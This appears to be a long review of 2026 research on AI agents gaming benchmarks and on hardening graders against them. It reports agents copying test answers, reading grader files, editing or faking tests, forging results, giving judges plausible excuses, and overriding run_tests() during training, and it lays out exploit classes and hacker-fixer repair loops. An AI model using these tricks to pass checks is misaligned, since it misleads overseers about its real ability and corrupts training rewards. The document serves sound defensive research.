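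*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls a pass "unearned" if the agent did not really solve the task. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if evidence shows how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. For reinforcement learning, any unearned pass is a false accept and should lose its reward, whether or not it is a violation. The distinction matters more when the developer decides what to repair, because unfinished work that passes calls for better tests, while an agent that reads the answer file calls for better access control.

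### Hidden scores under user pressure

A gap can also be small when the gaming is obvious. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave agents 34 machine learning tasks, each with a public evaluation set whose correct answers were in the agent's workspace. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one. A private set measured whether the agent's model had really improved.

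Chen and colleagues ran 13 models three times on each task, for 1,326 runs in all. They report 403 exploitative runs (about 30%) in their results but 462 in their conclusion. Every task had at least one exploitative run. In these runs, the agents mostly copied the public answers into their predictions or trained their models on them.

In a task on recognising historical Japanese characters, Opus 4.6 copied the public answers and scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private set. In a task on Russian text, Sonnet 4.6 copied the public answers and scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.97 on the private set. When the instructions forbade copying, Sonnet 4.6 solved the task without it and scored 0.97 on both sets. The gap between public and private scores was 100 points in the Japanese task and 3 in the Russian one, because it depends on how well the agent's program does without the copied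 answers. An alarm set to trigger at a gap of 10 points would have missed the copying in the Russian task.

The more capable models exploited the public answers more often. After five rounds, the rank correlation between private performance and exploitation was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In SpecBench, by contrast, the weaker models had the larger gaps, which is another reason to doubt that the gap there mainly measures gaming.

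Pressure made agents exploit the answers sooner. In a smaller experiment with 12 runs at each level of pressure, 25% of runs under polite encouragement had exploited the answers by round five, compared with 75% under angry demands. Under outright abuse, the share was 42%, lower than under angry demands. Private performance was also worse under angry demands than under polite encouragement.

### Correct answers from forbidden sources

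Hidden tests check only the result, so they can't detect an agent that gets the right answer improperly. For this reason, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) scores correctness and gaming separately. Its tasks cover data processing, log analysis, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. A grader recomputes the right results outside the agent's workspace, and rule-based checks search the agent's commands and file accesses for signs of gaming.

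In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identification numbers. An honest solution took about eight steps. In two steps, OpenAI's o3 listed the files, found an index that the grader used, and copied the numbers from it. The recomputation marked the answer correct, and the shortcut showed up only in the record of file accesses, so an evaluation that used hidden tests alone would have missed it.

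Across the 13 models, the share of runs with gaming ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. Their training differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Thaman checked by hand 50 runs that the rules had flagged and 50 that they hadn't, and found three false alarms among the flagged runs and no gaming among the unflagged ones.

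Thaman also joined tasks into chains, where each step uses the results of the one before. Gaming increased sharply when chains reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, and Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts when they can't verify their own work. If so, hidden tests might increase attempts at gaming while making them less likely to succeed. But longer chains also involve more work, and each model attempted only five chains of each length.

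### Judging models against known cheating

Measuring how much cheating a judge misses requires examples that are certain to be cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates them by making the tests contradict the task. In the one-off version, the researchers change one expected answer so that, for example, a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. In the conflicting version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The researchers instruct the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and stop if it finds a faulty test. Any program that passes therefore violates the written task.

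The experiment used 103 contest problems and 349 software repairs from SWE-bench, each in a one-off and a conflicting version. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that gave a different answer the second time it ran. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

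Gabor and colleagues object that correcting a wrong test can be helpful behaviour. The agents had explicit orders not to do so, but the objection is still a reason not to apply these rates to ordinary tasks with correct tests.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, used as judges, caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems. On software repairs, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Some cheating agents gave plausible excuses. One made a program prefer an outdated setting, as the altered test required, and said this kept the program compatible with older code. The judge accepted this, although the task was to stop using that setting.

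| Detector | What it examined | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests (Gabor and colleagues) | Heuristic or hardcoded programs that passed the visible tests on clear problems | 3 of 8 | 4 honest programs |
| GPT-5 (Gabor and colleagues) | 308 contest programs, 12 with confirmed gaming | 2 of 12 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (Zhong and colleagues) | Cheating on contest problems | 11–14% | No exact count |
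| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (Zhong and colleagues) | Cheating on software repairs | 35–58% | No exact count |
| GPT-5.4 (Chen and colleagues) | 214 rounds that people had also judged | 15 rounds | 2 rounds |

The judges in the table missed more cheating in large projects than in short programs. Hidden tests can't be influenced by a persuasive comment in the code, and they cost less to run than judges. Gabor and colleagues suggest using them as a first filter in large studies, so that judges have fewer programs to read. The filter would catch programs with memorised answers, but it would let through o3's copied identification numbers and any heuristic that suits the test pool.

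All these judges are older than the best models of late 2026. Luo and colleagues used a more careful procedure: one model reads the full record of an agent's actions, a second tries to overturn the verdict, and a third settles any disagreement. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and the procedure matched their labels on all 31. The other eight runs were probably the hardest, so this is weak evidence of how well the procedure handles unclear cases.

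### Removing the opportunity

Hidden tests can also prevent gaming. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to almost zero. This was likely given their design, because an agent has little chance of guessing which answer they altered. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the ordinary version of the benchmark, where agents use the tests to find their own mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them raised those scores again and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

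Thaman combined four defences: removing files the agent didn't need, randomising intermediate results, verifying each step, and running a stricter grader outside the workspace. Gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 models' separate rates, but the drop would be large from either starting point. The stricter grader was the most effective single defence, reducing gaming to 3.8%.

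*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two defences against scripted attacks on three machine learning tasks. Protecting the scoring code stopped the attacks that altered it, but the attacker could still read the test data during training. Blocking access to the test data prevented this, but left the scoring code open to alteration. Only the two defences together stopped every attack.

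Instructions also helped. When Chen and colleagues explicitly forbade any use of the public answers, exploitation fell from 12 of 12 runs to 1. A milder reminder that the answers belonged to a test set reduced it only to 9. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, which lowered GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting repairs from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Both experiments used models that had already been trained. During training, an agent that ignores such an instruction and passes still earns the reward, so the instruction may lose its effect.

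Low gaming rates on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. Thaman made the honest work harder while leaving the same shortcuts available, and gaming increased for all 13 models. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, a change too small to be certain for one model.

Newer models don't all continue the trend toward more gaming. Luo and colleagues compared models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, where many agents had found the reference solution in the project's version history. Among tasks that all the compared Anthropic models passed, the share with a confirmed violation rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5. It then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had none. The setups differed between models, which may explain part of the fall.

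## Experiments that attack and repair the grader in rounds

A challenger can also attack the grader by trying to earn full marks without doing the task. If the attack succeeds, the developer changes the grader. The changed grader may have other weaknesses, so researchers repeat the attack and repair, a process they call hardening. In experiments from 2026, the results depended heavily on whether two assumptions of programming contests held: that contestants can't tamper with the judging computer, and that correct programs pass the tests.

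### How many tasks an agent can game

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) begins with an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works at the command line. The researchers told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to pass each task's tests without doing the work. The models couldn't read the tests, but they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A judging model excluded the quarter of passing attempts that had solved the task honestly. The researchers checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

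The exact count is uncertain. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which released the attacks as a dataset, counts 331 tasks. A later paper by several of the same researchers counts 409 out of 1,860, or 22%. The smaller total leaves out duplicates, since some benchmarks share tasks. All three papers report 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted tasks. The models were told to cheat, so these figures don't measure how often agents cheat unprompted.

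In 2,243 of the attacks, the agent wrote a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic. For example, one task asked for a script that diagnoses failing disks from raw data. The agent's script ignored the data and took the diagnosis from the file names, which contained words like "healthy" and "failing". In 428 attacks, the agent replaced or altered system programs that the tests relied on.

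Many tasks had several weaknesses. One required a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and agents passed it with fake software packages, a fake running process, or a fake program that printed the three resolutions. A developer who blocked one of these methods would still have to find the other two.

Detecting attacks afterwards is also unreliable. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review the records, with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts. It caught 82% of the attacks when it could read the agents' reasoning, but only 44% when it saw only their actions and the results.

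### The hacker-fixer loop

The loop that Zhong and colleagues built uses three AI agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The solver first tries the unmodified task up to four times, and the researchers drop any task it can't solve. Each round then has three steps:

1. **Attack.** The hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It gets three attempts and sees a summary of its earlier failures in that round. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the grader robust.
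2. **Patch.** The fixer reads the record of the successful attack and changes the tests or their environment to block it. It may not change the task's instructions. If it decides that the "attack" was really an honest solution, it leaves the grader alone.
3. **Check.** The solver attempts the task honestly with the patched grader. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with the record of the failure.

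The third step is necessary because a fixer can change any part of the grader, and could block every attack by rejecting everything. A Codeforces hack doesn't need this step because it only adds a legal input, which correct programs will pass as long as the reference solution is right.

The hacker can read the grader's code, which an agent under evaluation normally can't. This helps a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might find without the code. In one task, the score was the time taken by a reference program divided by the time taken by the agent's program. The hacker slowed down the reference and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the code didn't find this attack in 49 attempts. The hacker loses its access after eight rounds, so that the last rounds are closer to real conditions.

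Fixers working on different tasks also share a pool of repairs. If many tasks use the same timing script, one fixer can repair it and the others can import the repair. When a fixer finds new repairs in the pool, it imports them, and its task has no attack that round.

### KernelBench: a perfect defence that rejected everyone

KernelBench asks agents to write fast programs for graphics processors and scores them by speedup. All 100 tasks in the experiment used the same grading script, so Zhong and colleagues evaluated the repaired script on one task, a matrix multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash both attacked and repaired the script. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then supplied 49 honest solutions, 49 attacks of its own and 133 attacks based on 15 publicly reported exploits.

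To save time, the researchers used the task's reference solution in place of the solver. While blocking exploits, the fixer disabled a standard way of loading custom code that the task's instructions demonstrated. The reference solution didn't use it, so it kept passing and nothing in the loop revealed the problem. After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. They made the same change to the graders from other rounds.

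| Grader | Known exploits that worked | Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 8, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Round 11, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 94% |
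| Round 13 (final), as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 13 (final), relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Against the relaxed graders, the success rate of Gemini's own attacks fell to 2% by round 2, then jumped to 61% at round 5. Before it was relaxed, the round 5 grader had stopped all of these attacks but had also rejected every honest solution, so its protection came largely from checks that were too strict to keep. By round 8, the loop had added defences that worked without those checks. Claude Opus 4.7 had no similar jump. Its success rate stayed at 2% with its own attacks and rose only from 11% to 15% with known exploits.

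In round 11, the fixer happened to test the grader on an honest solution it had written itself. The grader rejected the solution, so the fixer narrowed the faulty check, and 94% of Gemini's honest solutions then passed. Over the next two rounds, the fixer undid this repair by importing the old version of the check from the pool. The final grader rejected every honest solution. After the researchers relaxed it, it accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's.

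The pool still helped. The final grader for the matrix task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. With neither the pool nor access to the grader's code, the loop stopped after two rounds, and 52% of the known exploits still worked. That figure was 2% with access to the code alone and 6% with the pool alone.

The zeros come from one fixed set of attacks, which the researchers rescored against each version of the grader. The attackers never saw the repaired code or learned whether an attack had worked. Zhong and colleagues argue that such an attacker would have submitted the same programs to the repaired grader. That argument is reasonable for a single evaluation, but a model in training learns from each score and can adapt to the repaired grader.

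### Terminal-Bench: fewer attacks and fewer honest passes

The 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench were more varied, and each had its own tests. This time the loop used a real solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks succeeded in 39% of attempts before hardening and 17% afterwards. The success rate of eight exploits that people had discovered fell from 50% to 39%, and the rate of honest passes fell from 76% to 65%.

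Before hardening, an honest attempt was 37 percentage points more likely to pass than an attack that the model devised itself, and afterwards it was 48 points more likely. But the pass rates of known exploits and honest attempts both fell by 11 points, so an agent that already knew the exploits had as much reason to use them as before.

All eight exploits interfered with programs or settings that the tests relied on, and the tests ran in the same environment as the agent. In a version of the loop where the hacker couldn't read the grader's code, hardening raised these exploits' success rate from 43% to 51%, by a stricter count that excluded honest solutions. The repairs had added new components for the exploits to interfere with but hadn't blocked the exploits.

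Some honest solutions stopped passing because the tests allowed only one approach. In a task about repairing a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. This stopped agents from faking a success message, but it also rejected solutions that changed the formula legitimately.

Graders reject honest work even without hardening. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits agents that operate a computer through its screen and attributes 16 of 150 failures to the grader. A developer should therefore measure false rejects before and after each repair. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) adds checks to simple graders in stages to see which false accepts each check removes. The same method could show which check starts to reject honest work.

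Terminal-Bench's official repository has since adopted an earlier version of the loop to audit tasks. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 of the benchmark revised 28 of its 89 tasks after a community review. Changing the tests cannot repair some tasks. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

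### BenchJack

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for weaknesses that affect whole benchmarks. From past incidents, they identified eight classes of flaw:

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers within reach | The agent can read or download the expected answers |
| Running the agent's text as code | The grader executes text that the agent supplies |
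| Influence over a judging model | The judge treats part of the agent's answer as instructions |
| Loose text matching | A long answer passes because it happens to contain the right word |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some route to a pass skips the real check |
| Trust in altered reports | The grader believes results that the agent could have written |
| Unneeded permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't require, such as full control of the machine |

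Their auditing agent, BenchJack, maps how a benchmark grades work, searches it for these flaws, and builds an attack to get the highest possible score. It must run the benchmark the official way, without changing it beforehand. The attack may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks. On nine, it got full marks on about 90% to 100% of the tasks without solving any. On the tenth, AgentBench, it did so on a third of the tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than several other classes of flaw, but a single one could expose every task.

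Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. The patches stopped almost all of the original attacks, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the job was done. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks afresh, most of them were still easy to game:

| Benchmark | Tasks gamed before patching | Tasks gamed in the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
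| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

Only the first four fell by more than half. Wang and colleagues continued with those four, and after three rounds of patching, BenchJack could game fewer than 10% of the tasks on each. WebArena and OSWorld reached zero, though there may be attacks that BenchJack didn't find.

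This procedure had an attacker and a defender but no solver. One of the OSWorld patches automatically gives a score of zero on tasks where the expected answer comes from the agent's own machine. That prevents the agent from altering the answer, but an honest agent can't pass those tasks either. Given the KernelBench result, the zeros reported for OSWorld and WebArena would be more convincing if Wang and colleagues had also reported how many honest solutions still passed.

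### Why patches fail in a shared environment

A check that runs in the agent's environment depends on other programs to start it, read files and report the result. An agent with full control of the machine can replace any of them. Adding a second check to inspect the first doesn't solve this, because the second check depends on the same machine.

The Terminal-Bench patches included a defence against this kind of forgery. The grader placed a secret code before and after the test results and ignored any output outside the codes. BenchJack replaced a basic system program that the grader used to run the tests. The replacement wrote false results between the genuine codes, which marked where the results began and ended but did not show which program had written them.

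Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the grader read data produced outside the agent's control. The patches to SWE-bench Pro cut off network access, blocked changes to the main working folder and interpreted the test logs outside the agent's environment. BenchJack's new attack gamed 23% of tasks on Pro, compared with 80% on SWE-bench Verified.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, the later paper with the count of 409 tasks, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved the grader before running the rounds. They copied only the files needed for grading into a fresh environment and ran the tests there. Each repair then had to pass three checks. A reviewing model looked for changes to what the task required, the grader had to accept a stored collection of honest solutions, and a new solver had to complete the task.

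The experiment used 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that were known to be both solvable and open to attack. GPT-5.6-Luna did the hardening, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 attacked the result. The table gives the percentage of Opus 5's attempts that passed:

| Grader | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks after reading the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
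| Isolation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Isolation and up to 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Up to 15 rounds without isolation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Isolation and rounds, no checks on repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Most of the protection against known exploits came from isolation, which didn't reduce honest passes. Without isolation, 82% of those exploits still worked after the rounds of repair. Removing the three checks on repairs made the grader slightly harder to attack but reduced honest passes by a fifth.

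Repairing in rounds worked better than a single large repair. When the fixer received up to 15 attacks at once and made one repair without the checks, 72.5% of the attacks by a model that had read the grader's code still worked, and honest passes fell to 83.0%. The full loop's computing cost was about six times as high, which may explain part of the difference, but it was still cheap at about $1.45 per task.

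The last column of the table shows how much the results depend on what the attacker knows. On KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues reduced Opus 5's success rate to zero when it couldn't see the grader, but it still succeeded in 81% of attempts when it could. Many benchmarks publish their grading code, so an agent may have seen it in training.

The loop can also stop too early. In one KernelBench task, the hacker exploited the timing in several ways, such as storing a correct result and returning it when the grader reused the same input. After five repairs, the hacker failed three times and the loop marked the grader as robust. Opus 5 then found another attack, which moved the calculation to a processor that the timer didn't measure.

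### Keeping the answers outside

In that isolated grader, the agent's code still runs alongside the tests and can interfere with them. In November, *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) introduced SplitBench, which separates running the code from judging its output.

For the date-sorting task, a trusted program on a separate system would hold the lists of dates and the correctly sorted versions. It would send one unsorted list to the environment where the agent's function runs, then compare the list the function returns with the correct one. If the agent's code took over the whole environment, it could return any list, but it would still have to sort the dates to return the right one. Each test would use a new environment, so the code couldn't leave anything behind to influence the next test.

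Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer software projects. SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of agents' attempts. The researchers also assembled 429 attacks while converting the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of these and SplitBench accepted none, though the researchers had required each converted task to reject the attacks.

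In a harder trial, the researchers showed new attackers the grading code but kept the answers secret. Three quarters of the attacks failed. None of the others succeeded because of a flaw in SplitBench, and most exploited weak tests in the original tasks. For example, if every test list contained only dates from the same year, a function that ignored the year would pass, however well the developer isolated the grader. *BenchShield* (2026), which checks whether an agent obtained its score by a permitted route, has the same limit, because an agent can take a permitted route without doing what the task intended.

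Contest organisers worked on isolation long before AI agents existed. Houlamy and colleagues cite a survey by Mareš of attacks on contest judging systems, which recommends running submissions in a restricted environment with only a narrow connection to the trusted parts of the grader. Isolation is easier in a contest because a contestant submits a single program, which the judge compiles and runs on its own machine. An agent may submit a computer it has spent hours changing, and the developer must decide which of those changes are part of the answer.

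That decision can itself cause false rejects. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to write a program that classifies images. The fixer shortened the list of files that the grader would copy, and all 11 stored honest solutions still passed. A new solver then wrote a correct program, but the grader rejected it because it needed a file that wasn't on the list. The fixer added the file and kept the other defences.

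In a contest, someone would probably have complained. Contestants in Codeforces Round 891 noticed the illegal test inputs within hours, and the organisers regraded their programs. An agent in training can't complain when a correct solution scores zero, so the developer has to look for false rejects by testing the grader on varied honest solutions.

Some benchmark designers already attack their own graders before release. For *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long software projects, the designers kept the expected answers out of reach of the agent's code, attacked the graders, and added a check after each successful attack. They tested each new check against the attack and the reference solutions. On KernelBench, testing the grader against only the reference solution missed a fault that made the grader reject every honest solution.

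## What happens when challengers are part of training

In the hardening experiments, a successful attack changed the grader but not the attacker. A developer can also train the models on the results of challenges. The model that writes programs then learns from each counterexample, and the challenger learns which tests break programs. Four research groups tried versions of this in 2025 and 2026. They measured whether the models became better at writing or testing programs, but not whether the models gamed the tests less. The evidence on gaming comes from other experiments, in which researchers trained models on graders with a known flaw.

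### Code-A1: two models with opposing rewards

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a coder and a tester against each other. The coder writes a function that solves a problem. The tester reads the problem and the function, and writes tests to break it. Both start from the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and then learn separately. Each training step has four parts:

1. The coder writes eight solutions to a problem.
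2. For each solution, the tester writes eight sets of five tests. A test consists of an input and the answer the tester believes is correct.
3. A reference solution runs every input. A test is valid if the input causes no error, doesn't repeat another test in the set, and comes with the right answer. If only the answer is wrong, the system corrects it and still uses the test to grade the coder, but the tester gets no credit for validity.
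4. The system runs each solution on the new tests and on stored tests that earlier solutions failed. It then calculates the rewards and updates both models.

In Code-A1, as on Codeforces, a challenger that gets the answer wrong can't make a correct program fail. But Code-A1 has no validator to reject illegal inputs, so a correct program can lose reward on one if the reference solution returns an output for it.

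The rewards depend on the share of stored tests a solution passes (*old*), the share of new tests it passes (*new*), and the share of the tester's tests that are valid (*validity*):

coder's reward = ½ × (old + new)

tester's reward = α × validity + (1 − α) × ½ × (old − new + 1)

The weight α is 0.5 in the main experiments. If a problem has no stored tests yet, the coder's reward is *new*, and the tester's second term changes from ½ × (*old* − *new* + 1) to 1 − *new*.

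Suppose a solution passes 40% of the stored tests and 20% of the tester's new ones, and 80% of the new tests are valid. The coder earns ½ × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3. The tester scores 0.8 for validity and ½ × (0.4 − 0.2 + 1) = 0.6 for difficulty, so it earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The tester does well because its tests found faults that the stored tests missed.

The tester needs to be rewarded for both validity and difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that it settled on trivial tests when they rewarded only validity, and that training became unstable and the tests got much worse when they rewarded only difficulty.

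### Why one model in both roles may collude

If the tester in this example writes five easy, valid tests and the solution passes them all, the coder's reward rises to ½ × (0.4 + 1) = 0.7. The tester's reward falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ × (0.4 − 1 + 1) = 0.6.

| | Hard tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coder's reward | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Tester's reward | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A separate tester loses 0.1 by writing easy tests, so training pushes it towards hard ones. But a single model that benefits from both rewards gains 0.3 by writing easy tests for itself.

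This is why many self-play systems, in which one model writes both the program and the tests, don't show the model its program when it writes the tests. The tests are then too general to target a particular mistake. Wang and colleagues use separate models so that the tester can safely read the code.

They argue that a single model would collude but did not train one that could read its own code, so they have not measured how serious the problem is. Its severity probably depends on the training algorithm. If the algorithm compares each set of tests only with other sets for the same problem, the coder's higher reward doesn't directly encourage easy tests, and the pressure to collude would be weaker than the totals suggest.

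### The Mistake Book

Wang and colleagues call the collection of stored tests the Mistake Book. Each test has a failure count, which goes up when a solution fails the test and down when a solution passes it. When the count reaches zero, the system deletes the test.

Contests keep such tests permanently because new contestants keep arriving, and a test that everyone passed last year may still catch a mistake today. Code-A1 has only one coder, and the Mistake Book is meant to contain tests that are still difficult for that coder. If the book held 90 tests that the coder always passed and 10 that it always failed, the pass rate on old tests would be 90%, and progress on the difficult ten would hardly affect the reward.

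The disadvantage is that the coder can repeat an old mistake after its test is deleted. Forgetting seems to matter, because the smallest model's average score fell from 57.0% to 55.8% when the researchers removed the Mistake Book altogether. They did not try keeping every test. A developer could move the deleted tests to a separate set and run it occasionally without counting the results in the reward.

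### How much the tester helped

Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with two alternatives, training on a fixed set of tests and self-play. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks of short programming tasks.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Fixed tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
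| 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, which worked almost as well with fixed tests. Code-A1's lead over the fixed tests was at most about one point. The lead was smallest for the largest model, where it could easily be due to chance. The researchers describe the fixed tests as human-annotated, but the problems come from KodCode, a dataset described in its title as synthetic, so the comparison may be weak evidence about tests written by people.

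When the tester saw only the problem and not the coder's program, the smallest coder's average fell to 55.0%, below the result with fixed tests. In TestCase-Eval, models not trained as challengers gained little or nothing from reading a program, so using the code may be a skill that models have to learn. In one case, a function had to list every set of three numbers with a given sum, without repeats. The coder's solution passed the fixed tests and the untrained tester's tests, but it could list the same set more than once. After training, the tester exposed the mistake with the input −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

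The tester doesn't have to keep learning during the coder's training. The smallest coder reached 56.8% when the researchers used a fixed set of tests from the trained tester, and 57.0% against a live tester. Training a tester once and reusing its tests would be simpler, and the developer could check those tests before the run.

The reference solution is harder to do without. The best trained tester was only about 37% accurate on a separate benchmark of test writing, so many of its challenges would be wrong if nothing corrected them. The experiments also covered only single Python functions, and the models were far smaller than the leading coding agents of late 2026.

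The tester can't catch some kinds of gaming. Code-A1's grader checks whether the value a function returns equals the right answer. A function could pass every test by returning an object that compares equal to everything, a trick GPT-5 used in ImpossibleBench, and training would then penalize the tester for failing to break it. Wang and colleagues don't report looking for tricks of this kind.

### ATGEN, ACE and training on CodeHacker's tests

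*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains only the tester. The tester reads a faulty program and writes a test along with the answer it expects. It earns reward if that answer is correct and if the program fails the test. Once the tester can break a program, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, writes new solutions to the same problem until one passes the tester's latest test but fails the full test set. That program becomes the tester's next target.

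The 7-billion-parameter tester broke 14.4% of faulty programs before training, 34.0% after training on a fixed collection of them, and 37.0% when the harder targets were included. These changing targets thus added only three points to the gain of about 20 from the fixed collection. They were also difficult to find. GPT-4o-mini produced a suitable program 17.1% of the time with up to 10 attempts per problem, 23.0% with up to 20, and only 23.7% with up to 30.

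Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to write subtle, deliberate mistakes, which is cheaper than waiting for natural ones. The tester's success rate was 32.7% with these planted mistakes, compared with 36.2% with natural ones. Planted mistakes may therefore be a poor way to train challengers.

*ATGEN* then used the tester's tests to train a coder, which scored higher than coders trained on tests from two weaker testers. The study measured correct programs and successful challenges, but not gaming.

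In *ACE*, Huang, Yu and Wei (2026) used one model in both roles and judged its challenges without a reference solution. The tester gets only the problem and writes inputs without answers. A test counts as useful if it makes some of 16 candidate programs crash or run out of time while others finish. The system discards tests that every program fails, because the input may be invalid, and trains the model to avoid tests that every program finishes, which discourages easy tests.

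This method can find only crashes and programs that never finish. It would have missed Petra's first program, which gave a wrong answer without crashing. ACE therefore still needs ordinary tests with known answers. It trains the coder on at most two of the 16 programs, and these must pass at least 80% of the ordinary tests.

A four-billion-parameter model's score on CodeContests problems rose from 41.7% to 46.7% after this training. The size of the gain is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper gives the complete system a score of 34.8%. Huang and colleagues recognise that a coder could game the tests by catching every error and carrying on, so that a faulty program never crashes, but they don't measure how often this happens.

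CodeHacker's hacks also improved training. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice, once with the CodeContests+ tests and once with the hacks added, and rewarded only programs that passed every test. They tested both models on 287 AtCoder problems.

| Difficulty | Before training | Trained on original tests | Trained with hacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Medium | 63.2% | 58.8% | 66.2% |
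| Hard | 11.8% | 15.1% | 17.1% |

These percentages correspond to 122, 126 and 134 problems solved. The hacks therefore added about eight solved problems, which is encouraging but could partly reflect chance. On medium problems, training with the original tests made the model worse, possibly because these weaker tests rewarded wrong programs. Shi and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

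### Training on a grader that models can overwrite

To study gaming, researchers need a grader with a flaw and a way to tell when a model exploits it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-4B programming problems and told it that a function called run_tests() would check its answer. If the model's program defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one, and a version that did nothing earned full marks.

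The researchers neither mentioned this loophole nor trained the model to use it beforehand. They repeated each training run ten times with the problems in a different order, and counted a run as gamed if exploits outnumbered correct answers or if the model almost stopped giving correct answers. Without any countermeasure, all ten runs were gamed.

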